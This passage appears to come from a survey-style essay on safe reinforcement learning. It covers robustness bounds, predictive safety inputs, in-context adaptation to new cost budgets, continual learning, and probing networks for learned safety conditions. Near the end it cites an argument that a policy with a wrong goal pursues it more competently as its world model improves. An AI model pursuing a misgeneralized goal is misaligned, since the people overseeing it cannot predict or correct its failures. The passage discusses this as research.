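Here $L$ is how sharply the action probabilities change with the observation, $\epsilon$ is the size of the disturbance, $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and $C$ is the largest cost per step. The paper treats the term with $p$ as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. But with $\gamma=0.99$ and $C=1$, the bracket equals $p+99$, so keeping that distance lowers the bound by about 1 percent at most. By this formula, making the policy smoother (lowering $L$) helps much more.

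Another approach is to give the policy an input closely related to the condition. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained a second network to predict how many steps remain until a violation, and added its output to the driving policy's observations. They report that this made policies more robust to noise in the distance sensors and helped them transfer between the Waymo and NuPlan datasets of recorded traffic. When policies were tested on new scenarios from the dataset they were trained on, the average penalty for collisions and leaving the road fell for four of five algorithms with Waymo. With NuPlan, it fell for three and rose for two, in one case from 2.49 to 5.17. The predictor learns from the same episodes as the policy, so it can pick up the same misleading cues. For example, if violations in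 training always came after bends, it may predict one after every bend.

### A changed limit or budget

A policy can adapt to a new limit without changes to its weights if its input includes a growing record of earlier episodes. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set out the constrained version, in which the policy also receives its remaining budget and must keep the cost of every episode within that budget on tasks it was not trained on.

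Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to imitate a teacher program. In the speed-limit tasks, two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, had hidden limits, and the test used new ones. The teacher in these tasks explores until it first incurs a cost, then runs at the fastest speed that fits the remaining budget. In three navigation tasks, goals and hazards lay near the centre in training and near the edge in the test. The budget varied from test to test.

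The researchers compared this network with a version that also adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$ during the test. This version multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{-\lambda\hat c}$, where $\hat c$ is the action's predicted cost, and raises $\lambda$ after an episode whose total cost exceeds the budget. If $\lambda=2$ and two equally likely actions have predicted costs of 0 and 1, the action with cost 0 becomes about seven times as likely as the other.

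In the speed-limit tasks, the costs of both versions fell sharply after the first episode. A policy that had only learned to avoid the speeds penalized in training could not have adjusted to a new limit like this. Violations were still common. The network without the multiplier exceeded its budget in 36 percent of Ant episodes and 12 percent of HalfCheetah episodes, compared with 18 and 16 percent for the network with it. With the multiplier, the Ant violations were rarer but larger, exceeding the budget by an average of about 12 instead of 6, so the average excess over all episodes hardly changed.

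Training on data with varied budgets helped most clearly in DarkRoom, a grid world with hidden obstacles. Compared with a single fixed budget, it lowered the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points without the multiplier and 9.7 points with it, and it raised returns. In the other environments, it sometimes raised cost and sometimes lowered it.

These policies have learned how to respond to a new limit, but only when they receive a cost signal during the test. Because the limit is hidden, the robot has to exceed it to locate it, and a monitor has to report the violation. This does not count as internalizing the condition, because the definition excludes a monitor. It is still stronger evidence of flexibility than a low violation count in training.

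### Further training without the penalty

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. Its policies kept training while the task changed and the safety condition stayed the same. In one sequence, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee. Violations by an arm trained with CPO jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. The arm got worse at keeping the mug upright even though tipping it counted against CPO's cost budget throughout training.

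A policy trained with both a penalty and elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to parameters that mattered in earlier tasks, avoided these jumps. But it completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO, so the arm rarely got past the mug and had fewer chances to tip it.

Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting the parameters that mattered in low-cost situations, without adding a penalty to the reward. For a running robot with a speed limit, the total cost per task was 6,294, almost the same as the 6,423 with ordinary weight consolidation. With the penalty, it was 393. The policies without the penalty had never learned the condition, so this result does not show that further training erases a learned condition. The missing experiment is to train a policy with the penalty, continue training without it on tasks where violations earn nothing, and then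 return the policy to the old situations.

Some methods assume that policies will keep to the condition in new situations. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns from recorded data in two phases, first to lower the cost and then to raise the reward. It fine-tunes the network on the assumption that the safety learned in the first phase will last. The second phase still contains a cost term, so *LexiSafe* does not test what happens without one.

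If the rewards change as well, it matters whether the signal is a penalty or a constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers methods that infer constraints from demonstrations, compares the two on the same state. Suppose a shortcut through a forbidden state saves 3 points and the penalty is 5. The best policy takes the long way round. If the shortcut saves 8 points in a new environment, the best policy under the penalty takes the shortcut, while a constraint still rules out the state, whatever the reward. The constraint has this advantage only if it is still enforced when the new policy is trained, because a network does not retain a constraint from earlier training.

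### Looking inside the network

Researchers could also look for the condition in the network's internal activity. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) use a model checker to find the states a trained policy can reach that are relevant to a safety property. They run the network on these states, measure which neurons are active together, and use the resulting graph to rank neurons and find clusters. This shows which parts of the network are prominent in those states, but the evidence is correlational. It does not establish that any neuron represents the condition or that the policy would act differently without that neuron.

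*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a stronger method to study a different question, whether an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban forms plans. It trained probes, simple programs that read a concept from a network's activity, and found plans in the agent's network. Altering those plans changed the agent's moves.

For the vehicle, a researcher could train a probe to read the spare braking distance on roads where limits follow bends, then check whether it still works on straight roads. The probe could work even if the network does not use spare distance, because that distance is a simple function of the inputs. The researcher would therefore also have to alter the value inside the network and see whether the vehicle brakes earlier or later. No published study appears to have done this for a formal safety condition, so there is no direct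 evidence that any of these training signals makes a network represent the intended condition.

### Whether the distinction matters

A sceptic can object that the distinction between "tracking" and "avoiding" doesn't matter for safety. On this view, a policy only maps situations to actions, the labels are ones people attach to it, and safety depends only on where it fails. The objection is correct where a verifier has covered a whole region, because the proof holds there whatever the network has learned. The maze network also supports the objection, since neither label fits it.

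Nobody can test or verify every situation, but knowing whether a failure comes from a wrong rule or an isolated error helps predict failures in untested situations. If the vehicle speeds past a sign on one straight road because it has learned to slow for bends rather than signs, it should do the same on almost every straight road. If it made an isolated error, failures elsewhere should be scattered. Testing a handful of straight roads can therefore reveal more than testing thousands of further bends.

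Which repairs will work also depends on this distinction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a policy plans with an internal model of the world, a better model makes incompetent failures rarer, but it also makes a policy with the wrong goal pursue that goal more competently. On a wet road, a better estimate of how well the brakes work would make the policy that tracks the limit start braking at 75 m instead of 50, but it wouldn't help a policy that doesn't brake on straight roads at all.

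A mapping also describes a policy only at one moment, and many policies keep training after they are deployed. The two vehicles could both pass years of inspections on roads where speed limits drop at bends. After further training on roads where limits stay the same at bends, only one would still slow down for signs, although neither had broken a rule in the meantime.
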